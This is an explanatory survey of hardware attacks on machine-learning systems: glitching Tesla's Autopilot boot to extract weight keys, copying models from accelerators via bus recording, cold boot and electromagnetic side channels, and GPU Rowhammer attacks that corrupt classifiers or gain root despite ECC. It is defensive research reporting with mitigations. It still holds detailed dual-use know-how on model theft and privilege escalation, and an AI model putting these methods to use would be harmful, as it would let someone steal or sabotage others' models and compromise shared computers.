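Tesla switched to chips of its own design in 2019. The programme entry for *Back in the Driver's Seat*, a talk at the 2023 congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, describes how a team from TU Berlin gained full control of the Autopilot computer by voltage glitching. According to the talk's abstract on Podbean, the team could extract any code and user data, along with the unique key that identifies each computer to Tesla's servers.

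The attack was cheap. Notebookcheck's *Tesla's Autopilot hacked by German students* puts the tools at 600 euros, not counting time and expertise, and the circuit board came from a local scrap dealer (The Berliner, *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*). The researchers also recovered a video with GPS coordinates that the car's previous owner had deleted from the computer (SoS-VO, *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'*). A boot attack may therefore expose a former owner who believes their data is gone. The same access could also help investigators get camera recordings that might explain a crash, which Tesla's protections keep from third parties.

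In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues repeated the attack on Hardware 4, which Tesla introduced in 2023. On this computer, a security processor reads a root certificate from flash and compares its hash, a short fingerprint of the data, with one stored in the chip. Every later signature depends on that certificate. The team put its own certificate in the flash and glitched the comparison. The later checks, working as designed, then accepted software that the team had signed.

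Of 60,083 attempts on one Tesla chip, 292 succeeded, or about one in 206. At 33 attempts a second, that is about one success every six seconds. The attack was mostly the same as on the previous version, except that the team had to remove more components from the board. They found no new mitigations. Tesla designs these chips itself, so the result doesn't show how well the countermeasures in NVIDIA's newer chips work.

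Tesla had protected the weights more carefully than the start-up process. Its servers send the car encrypted weights, together with a key that only that car's computer can unwrap. A safety processor unwraps the key and encrypts it again under another key, which stays inside the encryption hardware. When the car needs the weights, it decrypts them in the neural processing unit's protected memory, and the decrypted weights never leave that memory.

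While the safety processor handles the weight key, it holds the key unencrypted in its ordinary memory, where an attacker's software can read it. Kühnapfel and colleagues list the key among the things an attacker can extract, and anyone who has it can decrypt the weight files. The chip's own root key seems to be safe because it is never exposed to software. They recommend keeping every key out of software's reach in the same way.

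Tesla could follow that advice in an update, at least for computers that still run its software. Replacing a stolen weight key would help less, because a computer the attacker controls would presumably receive the new key too, unless Tesla recognised that computer and cut it off.

### Copying a model in transit

Some devices make theft much easier. The Neural Compute Stick 2, for example, has to receive its model each time it starts. Treff (2021), in *Side-Channel Attacks against Neural Network Hardware Accelerators*, placed a recorder between the stick and its host computer and captured the whole transfer, including the weights and a description of every layer, all unencrypted. Treff worked out the format, partly from Intel's published source code, and converted the recording into a model that other hardware can run.

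The copy and the original disagreed on only one of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, a 9 that looked like a 4. The original gave 4 a probability of 49.95% and 9 48.41%, while the copy rated 9 slightly more likely than 4, probably because of rounding.

The attacker has to be recording while the model loads, but can trigger a load by unplugging the stick and plugging it back in. Treff demonstrated the full conversion only for small networks, and the copy replaced some layers with equivalent forms. A larger network with unusual layers would take more work to decode, but the recording would still contain its weights.

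*DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) used a cold boot attack to take the model from the host computer instead, in this case a Raspberry Pi. Memory chips lose their contents gradually after the power goes off, and cold slows the loss. The team chilled the Pi's memory, restarted the Pi from their own memory card, and saved what was left. The materials cost less than $10. At the lowest temperature, 99.96% of the data survived, but only 62% did when the chip was 20 degrees warmer.

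The team attacked six small image classifiers 100 times each and recovered the structure every time. The recovered weights contained a few errors, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.5%. Intel's software can encrypt a model file, but this did not prevent the attack because the host decrypts the file before using it.

With more errors in the weights, the copies lost up to 70% of their accuracy. Won and colleagues repaired them by running 10,000 unlabelled pictures through the original model and training each damaged copy to give the same outputs. This reduced the loss to between 3% and 8%. A thief who still has the working device can do this without the original training data.

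The simplest remedy is to erase memory at every startup, although Won and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker could disable that step. Intel recommended running the model in a secure enclave, a part of the processor that other software cannot read, but cheap host computers may not have one.

### Listening to the chip

Even if the model never crosses an exposed wire, an attacker can measure the accelerator's electromagnetic emissions while it computes. These most easily reveal the network's structure, meaning the order of its layers and their settings, such as the number and size of filters. Treff, Tiemann and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Machine Learning Models from IoT ML Accelerators*, used an oscilloscope costing less than $500 to recover the structure of a model on the Neural Compute Stick, but they did not recover any weights.

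*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovered much finer detail from Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator in Google's Coral boards and Pixel phones. The researchers recorded the chip's emissions while it ran an unknown network. They then ran each of about 5,500 possible first layers on the chip and kept the one whose emissions matched best. With that layer in place, they tried every possible second layer, and so on. For two layers, testing every combination would take about 30 million recordings, while testing one layer at a time takes about 11,000.

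Across 18 networks of 28 to 242 layers, the method got 99.91% of the settings right. One mistake was reporting 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. Each layer took around three hours, so a 75-layer network would take more than nine days.

This attacker needs extensive access to the device. They have to remove the fan and heat sink, feed inputs to the unknown network, and load their own networks for comparison. In the experiments, the board also signalled the start of each run.

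The 99.91% figure also leaves out part of the network's structure. In many modern networks, a layer combines the results of two earlier layers, and the emissions don't show which two. If the layer adds the results, the attacker can identify the earlier layers by setting some of the unknown network's weights to zero, though Kurian and colleagues consider how to do so outside their scope. This method fails if the layer places the results side by side, so their tests assumed that the attacker would guess correctly.

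*TPUXtract* recovers a network's structure but no weights, which limits its value against the many products that use a well-known public structure. However, an attacker who wants the weights of an unfamiliar network needs its structure first.

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, started from a known structure and recovered weights from two of NVIDIA's Jetson modules. A convolutional layer multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products one after another:

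*s*₁ = *w*₁*x*₁,  *s*₂ = *s*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂,  *s*₃ = *s*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃, …

The chip's emissions vary slightly with the number of 1 bits in each intermediate sum *s*. The attacker knows the inputs *x*, so for every possible value of *w*₁ they can predict how many 1 bits *s*₁ will contain on each run. Over millions of runs, the predictions for the correct value correlate with the measurements more strongly than those for any other value. Once *w*₁ is known, the attacker does the same for *w*₂. For 16-bit weights between −5 and 5, there are 35,330 values to try each time.

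On the older Jetson Nano, this yielded 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image classifier. Recording took ten days, and each weight then took about six minutes to compute. At that rate, a single computer would need more than 11 years for a million weights, though the work is easy to divide among many machines. Horvath and colleagues believe that they lack the means to extract a full model but that a state or a well-funded company could do it.

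Recording measurements took less time on the newer Orin Nano, but recovering weights from them was harder. The team recovered 316 weights, all from the first layer. In later layers, the chip adds four products of 8-bit weights in one step, so an attacker would have to guess four weights together, with about 4.3 billion combinations. The attacker could avoid this by using inputs that set three of the four products to zero. That worked on a separate single-layer network, but nobody knows yet whether an attacker can produce such inputs in the deep layers of a real network.

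As a defense, the chip could perform its multiplications in random order or mix random numbers into them, though either would slow it down. NVIDIA advised following its guidelines for preventing physical access, but this helps little when a company's own customers might steal the model.

Emissions can also reveal the data that a device is processing. In *Leaking at the Edge* (2026), Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed images that an Edge TPU was analysing. In this profiled attack, the attacker first studies how the emissions depend on known inputs, then uses a generative neural network to help turn new measurements into images. Such a network may fill gaps with plausible detail, so a convincing reconstructed face may differ from the one the camera captured.

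This attack does not recover the model, and it is of little use to a camera's owner, who can usually see the pictures anyway. It matters when someone else gets hold of a device that handles medical images or faces. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues point out in *On Implementation-level Security of Edge-based Machine Learning Models* that the device has to decrypt an input before the network can process it, so encrypting the pictures on their way to the device doesn't prevent the attack.

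### What a stolen model is good for

A thief can run the copied model without paying for a licence and can also use it to prepare further attacks. The thief can search the copy for the bits that would do the most damage if flipped, as Wang and colleagues' attacker does with a public model.

A list of single bits is of little use to an attacker with a coil, but more useful to one with a laser or one whose program can flip bits in memory.

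An attacker may need to know only the model's structure to carry out a glitch attack. *TPUXtract* also finds when each layer begins, and Ordoñez and Yang's clock glitches did the most harm in the final layer. An attacker who can recognise that layer in the device's emissions could time a glitch without a trigger signal from the device, though *TPUXtract* does not test this.

A copy of the model is even more useful for making adversarial inputs. To make one efficiently, the attacker needs to know how the scores change when each pixel changes, which can be computed from a copy of the model but not read from a locked camera. Won and colleagues found that about 98% of adversarial images made for a classifier also worked on a copy of it, and 82% to 89% worked on copies repaired after heavier damage. An attacker needs the reverse, images made on the copy that work on the original, but two models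 with nearly identical weights should share most of their weaknesses.

An attacker with physical access to one camera who wants to fool many cameras that run the same model therefore gains more by copying the model than by causing faults in that one camera.

A thief gains much more from a model's weights than from its structure. In one of Won and colleagues' comparisons, a thief who had the structure and a tenth of the training data trained a new model from scratch, and it was about a third less accurate than the original. When the thief instead started from the damaged weights and trained on the original model's outputs, the accuracy loss was only about 4%.

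### Is it enough to encrypt the stored model?

Encrypted storage protects the model against the simplest theft, in which someone removes the memory card or flash chip and copies it. It does not protect against a thief who takes the whole device, because the device decrypts the model by itself when switched on. Most cameras and sensors have to restart after a power cut with nobody there to type a password, so they must contain everything needed for decryption.

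How much encryption achieves depends on where the device decrypts the model and where it keeps the key:

| Where decryption happens | Where the key is | What can still expose the model |
|---|---|---|
| In the host computer | In the host's memory | A cold boot attack, or a recorder on the link to the accelerator |
| Inside the accelerator | Briefly in a processor's ordinary memory | A boot glitch, followed by software that reads the key |
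| Inside the accelerator | Only in the encryption hardware | Emissions during the computation, or a boot glitch if the attacker's software can make the hardware decrypt for it |

The last arrangement is by far the strongest. Reading millions of weights from emissions is slow and expensive, and software that can use a key but not read it works only on that device. Maji and colleagues' accelerator comes close to this arrangement because it decrypts blocks of weights inside the chip.

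Encrypting the weights may not hide the model's structure. An accelerator that keeps its weights in a separate memory chip has to fetch them, and encryption doesn't hide the addresses or timing of those fetches. Batina and colleagues describe an earlier attack that used this access pattern to narrow the structure of two well-known image networks down to a few possibilities. The attacker had to observe the memory traffic, for example with a probe on the bus.

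*FATCAT* showed that encryption alone doesn't stop tampering. To prevent both theft and tampering, a manufacturer also needs an integrity check and a boot process that can withstand a glitch.

A manufacturer could also have a server release the key each time the device starts, unless the owner has reported the device stolen. This would stop a thief who switches the device on later, but not an owner who attacks their own device. The device also could not restart without a network connection.

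## How can one tenant of a shared GPU corrupt another tenant's model?

A tenant can corrupt another tenant's model with Rowhammer by reading only their own data. In 2025, Lin and colleagues used a Rowhammer attack called GPUHammer to flip one bit on an RTX A6000, which reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. The attack works only if at least seven conditions hold at once.

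### From a leaking cell to a flipped bit

A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge on a capacitor, with a transistor as the switch. To access any byte, the chip activates the whole row that contains it, which copies the row's contents into a row buffer. Each bank has one row buffer, so the chip must close the active row before it can activate another in the same bank.

Each opening and closing slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows, and their cells lose a little charge. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016), in *RowHammer*, list three possible causes: electromagnetic coupling, tiny conductive bridges between cells, and stray high-energy electrons. Ordinary programs soon move on to other rows, and the next refresh makes up the loss. But if a program opens a row every *t* seconds and the refresh comes every *T* seconds, a neighbouring cell can flip when

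*T* / *t* ≥ *H*

where *H* is the number of activations that this cell can withstand between refreshes.

Kim and colleagues measured *H* in their original 2014 study. They tested 129 memory modules for ordinary computers and flipped bits in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. With one activation every 55 nanoseconds, about 1.16 million fit into a 64-millisecond refresh period, and the weakest cells flipped after 139,000. When the team left more than 500 nanoseconds between activations, fewer than 128,000 fit into the period, and no cell flipped. Reading a single address repeatedly also flipped no bits, because the row stayed open.

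Each cell flipped only from charged to discharged. Some cells store a 1 as charge and can only flip to 0, while others store a 0 as charge and can only flip to 1. An attacker who wants to turn a 0 into a 1 in a weight's exponent therefore needs a cell that stores 0 as charge. Over 70% of the affected cells flipped in every one of ten tests, so an attacker can find a weak cell first and use it later.

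### Refreshing the neighbours of busy rows

The simplest defence is to refresh the memory more often. Kim and colleagues saw no bit flips when they refreshed it at least every 8 milliseconds, but that requires at least eight times as many refreshes, which reduces performance and uses more energy. Mutlu (2023) reports in *Retrospective* that almost all system vendors still raised their refresh rates to some extent, because they had no other practical remedy for machines already in use.

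Kim and colleagues proposed a cheaper method. Whenever a row closes, the memory refreshes one of its two neighbours with a small probability, such as one in a thousand. A particular neighbour then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a refresh each time, and the chance that it gets none during 139,000 activations is

(1 − 1/2,000)^139,000 ≈ 10⁻³⁰

If the cell can withstand only 12,300 activations, the same calculation gives 0.2%, which a patient attacker could exploit. Memory with weaker cells therefore needs a higher refresh probability, and the extra refreshes take up more of its time.

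Memory makers introduced a different defence, target row refresh, with DDR4. The chip tracks the rows activated most often and refreshes their neighbours during the regular refreshes. The makers claimed that this memory was free of Rowhammer, but Mutlu and others refuted the claim in 2020. The chip can track only a limited number of rows, so a program that hammers more than that can hide the rows next to its target among decoys.

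By then, Rowhammer was a well-known way to attack computers through their main processor. In 2015, Google's Project Zero had used it to take over a machine from an ordinary program. Memory cells had also become easier to disturb as they shrank. Lin and colleagues cite the number of activations needed to flip a bit as 139,000 for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for DDR4, and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power kind.

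### Why graphics cards looked safe

A discrete GPU, which has its own memory on a separate card, is a harder target. The attacker has to know which addresses lie in neighbouring rows, and NVIDIA does not publish this layout. On a CPU, privileged software can see the physical addresses, but on NVIDIA's GPUs even administrators cannot see them.

GPU memory is also slower to read, taking about 300 nanoseconds per read compared with about 60 on a CPU. It is refreshed at least every 32 milliseconds, while CPU memory may allow 64. In 32 milliseconds, a simple program that waits for each read manages only about 100,000 activations. If it has to spread them over 20 rows to get past the chip's defence, each row gets 5,000, which is probably too few to flip a bit.

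Lin and colleagues worked out the memory layout by timing reads. Reading two addresses together takes longer if they lie in different rows of the same bank, because the chip has to close one row before it opens the other. Read times also vary because some memory chips are farther from the GPU's computing cores, so the team compared only addresses that took about the same time to read individually. Mapping each bank took four hours, but they had to do it only once because the layout stayed the same after a restart.

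The attack solved the speed problem by sending requests from many GPU threads at the same time, so the memory was rarely idle between requests. This raised the rate to about 620,000 activations in 32 milliseconds, close to the physical limit of about 700,000.

The chip's defence was undocumented, so the team inferred its limits by experiment. They hammered different numbers of rows in a bank containing a cell they knew to be weak. The cell flipped only when they hammered 17 or more rows, which suggests that the chip tracks 16 rows per bank. They also paused their reads whenever the memory refreshed, so that the same rows kept escaping the defence.

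This left the attack a narrow margin. The card sent a refresh command every 1.4 microseconds and took about 16,400 commands, or about 23 milliseconds, to refresh all its memory (Lin and colleagues also give 22). In the strongest version of the attack, the program opened each of 24 rows once between commands, so each row got about 16,400 activations per refresh period. The weakest cell needed about 12,300 to flip.

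### Eight flips and what they did

Lin and colleagues searched four memory banks on each of three GPUs for bit flips. They found eight on an RTX A6000, with at least one in each bank searched, and none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080.

Eight vulnerable cells is a small number for a card with 48 gigabytes of memory, but the search covered only about 1% of it. The team measured about 64,000 rows of two kilobytes in each bank, or 128 megabytes, so the card has about 384 banks. The eight cells had thresholds between 12,300 and about 16,000 activations, just within the attack's reach, so the search would have missed a cell that needed 17,000. The count therefore reflects the strength of this attack more than the quality of the memory. In later work, Lin and colleagues flipped more than 14,000 bits per bank on an A6000.

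The same caution applies to the two cards without flips. The A100 uses HBM2e, and earlier tests on the related HBM2 found a threshold of around 20,000. If the A100's cells are similar, this attack could not have reached that threshold. The A100's memory chips also have their own error correction, which could have hidden single flips. The RTX 3080 uses GDDR6, as the A6000 does, but its chips are different. Lin and colleagues say they tested so few cards because GPU memory is soldered in place, so every further sample means buying or renting another expensive GPU.

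For the attack on a model, the team used four of the six cells that flip from 0 to 1. The victim was a program running image classifiers with 16-bit weights. These are the results for ResNet-50, which normally classifies 80.26% of the test images correctly:

| Flip | Bit of the weight | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Top exponent bit | 0.08% |
| D3 | Top exponent bit | 0.02% |
| B1 | Lowest mantissa bit | 80.24% |
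| B2 | A higher mantissa bit | 80.24% |

D1 and D3 left the network no better than guessing. Either one also cut the accuracy of the other four classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3) to 0.12% or less, while B1 and B2 hardly changed it.

These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model and flip. In each attempt, the team moved the model in memory by a random distance, so that the weak cell held a bit of a different weight. Far fewer attempts were enough with D1, where the five models lost an average of about 20% of their original accuracy after two placements and more than 99% after eight. This fits Hong and colleagues' simulations. If 45% of weights are sensitive, which is about the middle of their range, the chance that all eight placements miss a sensitive weight is 0.55⁸, or less than 1%.

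No flip seriously damaged models with 32-bit weights. A 32-bit weight takes up four bytes, with its top exponent bit in the last one, and none of the suitable cells were in that byte. Moving the model did not help the attacker, because the allocator moved it in steps of 256 bytes, so each cell kept its position within a weight. This is weak evidence that 32-bit models are safer, because if flips fell evenly on all 32 bits, six upward flips would all miss the top exponent bit 83% of the time. Lin and colleagues expect that a longer search would find a cell in the right position.

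### The conditions of the attack

GPUHammer works against another tenant only if all of the following are true:

1. The attacker runs their own programs on the victim's GPU.
2. The tenants share the GPU by time-slicing, and the victim's data stay in memory during the attacker's turns.
3. The victim's data lie in the same bank as the attacker's, in rows close enough to disturb.
4. The allocator, the software that hands out GPU memory, reuses freed memory at once.
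5. ECC is off. All eight flips were single ones, which ECC would have repaired.
6. The card has cells weak enough for this attack to flip.
7. One of those cells holds a sensitive bit of the model and flips in the harmful direction.

The fourth condition lets the attacker decide where the victim's model goes. The attacker reserves a large area of memory, finds a weak cell in it, and frees the piece containing that cell while keeping the surrounding rows. When the victim then loads a model, the allocator puts part of it in the freed piece. Lin and colleagues assumed that the tenants' memory is managed by RAPIDS Memory Manager, a popular machine-learning allocator that reuses memory this way. NVIDIA's standard allocation function waits longer before reusing memory, and the researchers left attacks on it to future work. An allocator that delays reuse of freed memory or places data at random would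 also hinder the attacker, but it may need more memory.

The experiment also required a lot of free memory. Lin and colleagues reserved 47 of the card's 48 gigabytes to work out its memory layout, and found that the layout was stable for allocations of that size. A tenant could not reserve that much while someone else's model was loaded. An attacker would have to prepare the attack while the card was nearly empty and stay on it until a victim arrived, or find a method that needs less memory.

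Some of the conditions are common in practice. *GPUBreach* reports two cloud providers that offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues used a stronger attack and found nearly all of the A6000s they tested to be vulnerable, so weak cells are not limited to one bad card. But all of the conditions must hold on the same card at the same time. Lin and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a workstation, where they could arrange this themselves, not against a stranger in a commercial cloud.

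### How the odds fall

Once the other conditions are met and the attacker knows of a cell like D1, they are almost certain to ruin a 16-bit classifier within eight placements. Each placement requires the victim to reload the model, which the attacker can't normally force. The team made 50 attempts in about half an hour, but if a company restarts its service once a day, eight placements would take eight days.

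An attacker who does not yet know a useful cell has to search the victim's actual card. Lin and colleagues found an average of 1.5 upward flips per bank. If these fall evenly on the 16 bits of a weight, each has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the top exponent bit, and the chance of finding at least one useful cell in *n* banks is

1 − (15/16)^(1.5 *n*)

That gives a 9% chance of finding a useful cell in one bank, 32% in four, and about 50% in seven. Searching seven banks would take almost nine days at 30 hours per bank, or twice as long if another tenant uses the GPU half of the time. Lin and colleagues found two useful cells in four banks, so either they were lucky or the flips are not evenly distributed. Most of the eight flips were at three of the eight bit positions in a byte. With 32-bit weights, the chance per flip is only 1 in 32, which roughly doubles the search time needed for a 50%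 chance.

The attacker's odds are much worse without control over where the model is placed in memory. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, which at 16 bits each take up about 50 megabytes, or about 0.1% of the card's memory. If the model could be loaded anywhere, it would cover a given weak cell about once in a thousand loads, and fewer than half of those loads would put a sensitive weight in that cell. An attacker with one useful cell would need about 2,000 loads on average, although having several such cells would reduce that number. A large language model that fills most of the card would cover the weak cell far more often, but it would leave the attacker few rows of their own to hammer.

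The attack works only if all the remaining conditions hold, so it fails if the victim turns on ECC, has a MIG partition or a whole GPU, or uses a card whose cells can withstand more than 16,400 activations. For a tenant who can choose settings, these protections are much more reliable than hoping the attacker has bad luck with placement.

The damage from a successful attack may not last long. Testing the model on reference images would reveal the collapse in accuracy, as on an edge device, and reloading the model would fix it. But the new copy may land on the same weak memory cell, and an attacker who is still on the card could then corrupt it again.

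### Compared with holding the chip

A co-tenant has less choice than an attacker with an electromagnetic coil, but can cause a much smaller fault. In Breier and colleagues' experiment, one electromagnetic pulse changed about two million bits in a memory chip. Rowhammer can change a single bit, repeatedly at the same address, without damaging the hardware. The attacker needs only a rented GPU, and neither a metal cover nor a voltage sensor would hinder the attack.

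However, which cells are weak and which way they flip depends on the card. An attacker with a laser can aim at a chosen bit, while a co-tenant has to try to move the victim's data onto the card's weak cells. GPUHammer did not target a particular weight. Untargeted damage is enough to ruin a classifier, because so many weights are sensitive, but a backdoor usually requires flipping particular bits in particular weights.

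Rowhammer can corrupt only data in DRAM, while an attacker with physical access to the device can disturb a calculation in progress or make the processor skip a security check.

### Remote faults on a phone

An attacker can cause the same kind of fault in an edge device without touching it. In *Grand Pwning Unit*, Frigo, Giuffrida and colleagues (2018) flipped bits in a phone's memory from a web page and took over its browser in under two minutes. The victim only had to open a page containing the attacker's code, which could be hidden in an advertisement.

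The page used WebGL, a standard that lets websites draw with the device's GPU. Web page code running on the phones' Arm CPUs could not clear the caches quickly enough to hammer the memory behind them. The GPU's caches were small and behaved predictably, so the attack could get past them. A timing side channel then helped the attacker find neighbouring memory rows. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Integrated GPUs may allow side-channel and rowhammer attacks using WebGL ("Glitch")* (2018), the attack is feasible only where the CPU and GPU share memory, as they do in smartphones. A desktop graphics card has its own memory, so hammering it does not directly disturb the computer's main memory.

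The demonstration worked on phones with Snapdragon 800 and 801 processors, such as the Nexus 5, which were about four years old at the time. According to *GLitch*, VUSec's page about the attack, other graphics processors would need a new version of the attack, and the phone's memory must be very vulnerable. Chrome and Firefox disabled a precise timer that the attack had used, and Google closed the remote route on Chromebooks with Chrome OS 65 in April 2018, according to The Chromium Projects' *GLitch vulnerability status*. These changes made it harder to find the right memory rows but did not strengthen the memory cells.

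Frigo and colleagues attacked the browser rather than a neural network. But a phone that runs a model from its main memory keeps the weights in the same kind of DRAM, so a program on the phone might be able to corrupt them without the owner's password or physical access to the hardware. The program would first have to find weak memory cells and get the weights placed in them, as an attacking tenant must on a shared GPU.

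## How far have memory attacks on GPUs gone, and which cloud configurations do they miss?

In July 2025, a Rowhammer attack on a GPU could ruin an image classifier. By August 2026, a program without administrator rights could use Rowhammer on a GPU to take over the whole computer, in one case with the GPU's error correction switched on. All the successful attacks have been on cards from NVIDIA's 2020 Ampere generation with GDDR6 memory. Several other cards showed no bit flips, and many of the configurations that large clouds rent are still untested.

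### Why attackers moved on to page tables

GPUHammer could corrupt only data that happened to be in a weak cell, and the victim could repair the damage by reloading the model. Flipping a bit in a page table gives an attacker much more control.

Each program on a GPU uses its own virtual addresses, which its page tables translate into physical ones. The GPU divides its memory into blocks called pages, and each page-table entry holds the number of one physical page plus a few extra bits, such as one that makes the page read-only. A program can't read another program's data because none of its page-table entries point to it, and it can't change those entries because only the more privileged driver may write to them.

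NVIDIA's GPUs keep these tables in ordinary GPU memory, where Rowhammer can alter them. In the entries that *GPUBreach* attacked, flipping bit *b* of the page number moves the destination by

2^(*b* + 4) bytes

where *b* is the bit's position in the whole entry. A flip at bit 20 moves it by 16 megabytes, and one at bit 31 by 32 gigabytes. One of the attacker's virtual addresses then leads somewhere it shouldn't. The attacker arranges the memory so that this place holds another of their own page tables, which their program can now rewrite like ordinary data. After that, the program can point its addresses at any page in the GPU's memory, without another flip.

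The entry also has a field that determines whether a page is in the GPU's memory or the computer's main memory, which the GPU can read and write directly. An attacker who changes this field may be able to reach the operating system's record of each program's rights and give their own program root access (full administrator rights). The IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a device can access, is supposed to prevent this.

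Hu and colleagues estimate that 4.7% of bit flips are usable in their attack, GDDRHammer, because a flip must meet two conditions. First, it must hit one of the 16 useful bits in a 128-bit page-table entry, which is a 12.5% chance. Second, the driver keeps page tables and user data in separate two-megabyte blocks, so a block boundary must lie between the attacker's rows and the weak row. Consecutive rows are about 768 kilobytes apart, which makes the chance of this 37.5%. In practice, 9.2% of the flips were usable, because some rows disturb cells more than one row away in the address order. At that rate, GPUHammer's eight flips would have included fewer than one usable flip on average.

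### Three takeovers in April 2026

The Hacker News (2026) reported on three new attacks in April 2026, all of which go through page tables. Their results compare as follows:

| | GDDRHammer | GeForge | GPUBreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards attacked | RTX A6000 | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | RTX A6000 |
| Bit flips | 1,032 per gigabyte on average | More than 1,100 on the RTX 3060 | 34 in six memory banks |
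| Access gained | All GPU and main memory | All GPU and main memory, root | All GPU memory, root |
| Works with the IOMMU on? | Only within GPU memory | Only within GPU memory | Yes |
| Works with ECC on? | No | No | No |

Hu and colleagues got more bit flips by hammering the rows on both sides of the target and timing their accesses to avoid the memory chip's defence. Cells that needed about 13,000 activations from one side flipped after about 8,500 from both. They found flips on 16 of 17 A6000 cards. Those 16 ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte, so a tenant's exposure depends heavily on which card the cloud assigns. Once the team had located a usable flip, they gained access to all of main memory in 63 seconds on average over 100 trials.

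In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues flipped a bit one level higher, in the directory that points to the page tables. This made the GPU use a page table that the attacker had forged. Their main target, the RTX 3060, is a common desktop card, so the problem isn't limited to workstations and servers.

GDDRHammer and GeForge can reach main memory only if the IOMMU is off. This is common; *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes it as the default BIOS setting.

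GPUBreach gets around the IOMMU by exploiting errors in NVIDIA's driver. Even with the IOMMU on, the GPU can write to a small area of main memory that it uses to exchange messages with the driver. The driver runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and uses some numbers from these messages without checking them. A false message length made the driver copy data past the end of its buffer and overwrite a pointer. This let the attacker change any four bytes of kernel memory, which was enough to gain root access. The attack assumes that a side channel has already revealed certain kernel addresses.

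The researchers found dozens of similar unchecked values in the driver. NVIDIA could fix these in software, unlike the weak memory cells. After such a fix, the attacker would still control the GPU's memory, but could take over the rest of the machine only if the IOMMU were off or the software had another flaw.

### What the attacker can do to a model

Control of the GPU's memory also makes it easier to sabotage a model. *GPUBreach* describes changing a single instruction in cuBLAS, an NVIDIA library that performs the matrix arithmetic in many neural networks. The change reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80% to about 0.1% and altered their running time by less than 7%.

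The attackers first had to find the right instruction among 5,436 candidates in the library. In 1,000 random attempts over 24 hours, they found none that ruined every model. A systematic search took less than two hours by disabling large parts of the code and then narrowing down which parts mattered. An attacker who knows which version of the software the victim runs can do this search in advance.

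GPUHammer's effect depended on which weight was stored in the weak memory cell, but changing the library affects every model that uses it. A checksum of the weights doesn't detect this change because the weights are intact. Testing the model on a few reference images would still reveal such a large loss of accuracy.

The attacker can also steal data. The researchers copied the weights of a language model from a running server. They also tried to read secret keys that stayed in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, and recovered the full key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. For a company that keeps its weights secret, theft could be worse than sabotage, because reloading the model doesn't undo the theft.

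### GPUThor's extra flips

ECC stopped all of these attacks because they relied on single-bit flips, which it corrects. For GPUThor, Lin and colleagues therefore looked for a way to flip two or three bits close together, which requires producing many more flips overall.

Earlier attacks used most of their activations on decoy rows. Activating the important rows more often is difficult because a GPU merges repeated requests for the same row into one activation. Lin and colleagues found a form of request that the GPU does not merge. They also inferred that the memory chip's defence acts only about once every 72 refresh commands. GPUThor reached about 110,000 activations of a row per refresh period, 6.6 times as many as GPUHammer. The weakest cells on the four cards needed between 12,300 and 15,800 activations to flip.

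These are the results with ECC off. The times cover the whole takeover, including the search for a usable flip:

| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Takeover with GPUHammer's method | Takeover with GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 114,000 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 377,000 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 75,000 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4000 | 72,000 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

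Lin and colleagues say that GPUThor produces up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks, but that figure compares GPUThor's results on an A5000 with the original GPUHammer results on an A6000. On the same cards, GPUThor produced 143 to 2,602 times as many flips as GPUHammer.

The shorter search matters most for attackers in the cloud. GPUHammer's method took about 20 hours to find a usable flip on the A6000, so a tenant who paid by the hour might lose access to the card before finding one. The shorter search removes that obstacle on these four cards when ECC is off.

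### Root access with ECC on

The GPUThor paper reports root access with ECC on for one of four cards, the team's own A6000. The other three were rented, and the provider did not let the team turn ECC on. Press accounts disagree about this result. The Next Web says the attack gave root access with ECC on for all four cards, while Kaspersky (2026) calls the attack "partially effective" and largely theoretical.

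With ECC off, Lin and colleagues counted how often two or more bits flipped within the same 16 bytes, the amount of data that one ECC check byte covers. They found 387 double flips and two triple flips across the four cards, with 306 of the doubles and both triples on the A5000. These are the errors ECC would be expected to face. The team then tested ECC by turning it on and hammering four banks of the A6000, which produced 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent miscorrection.

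In the silent miscorrection, ECC handled three bit flips as a single-bit error and recorded an ordinary corrected error. The program kept running with a corrupted page table, and the team used GPUBreach's method to gain root access with the IOMMU on.

Uncorrectable errors were also exploitable, even though the GPU detects them and stops every program. Stopping the programs takes up to 10 milliseconds, and until then the attacker's program can use the corrupted page table. With the IOMMU off, the final steps to root took less than one millisecond, and the attacker kept root access after the GPU had stopped. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable positions. GPUBreach's longer route through the driver is hard to complete in 10 milliseconds, so the team did not show this version of the attack with the IOMMU on.

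Both versions required about four days of preparation. The team located the weak bits one at a time, because flipping two together would have caused an uncorrectable error and made the GPU replace the row. The attack then took less than two minutes. The team assumed the attacker was the GPU's only user, which makes the memory layout easier to predict.

Kaspersky's description is too dismissive, because the team gained root access on a real card with NVIDIA's recommended protection on. But the result with both ECC and the IOMMU on depends on a single triple flip. The A6000 showed no triple flips in the earlier test with ECC off, so another attacker might have to search much longer. An A5000 would probably be an easier target, but that is a guess until someone tests one with ECC on.

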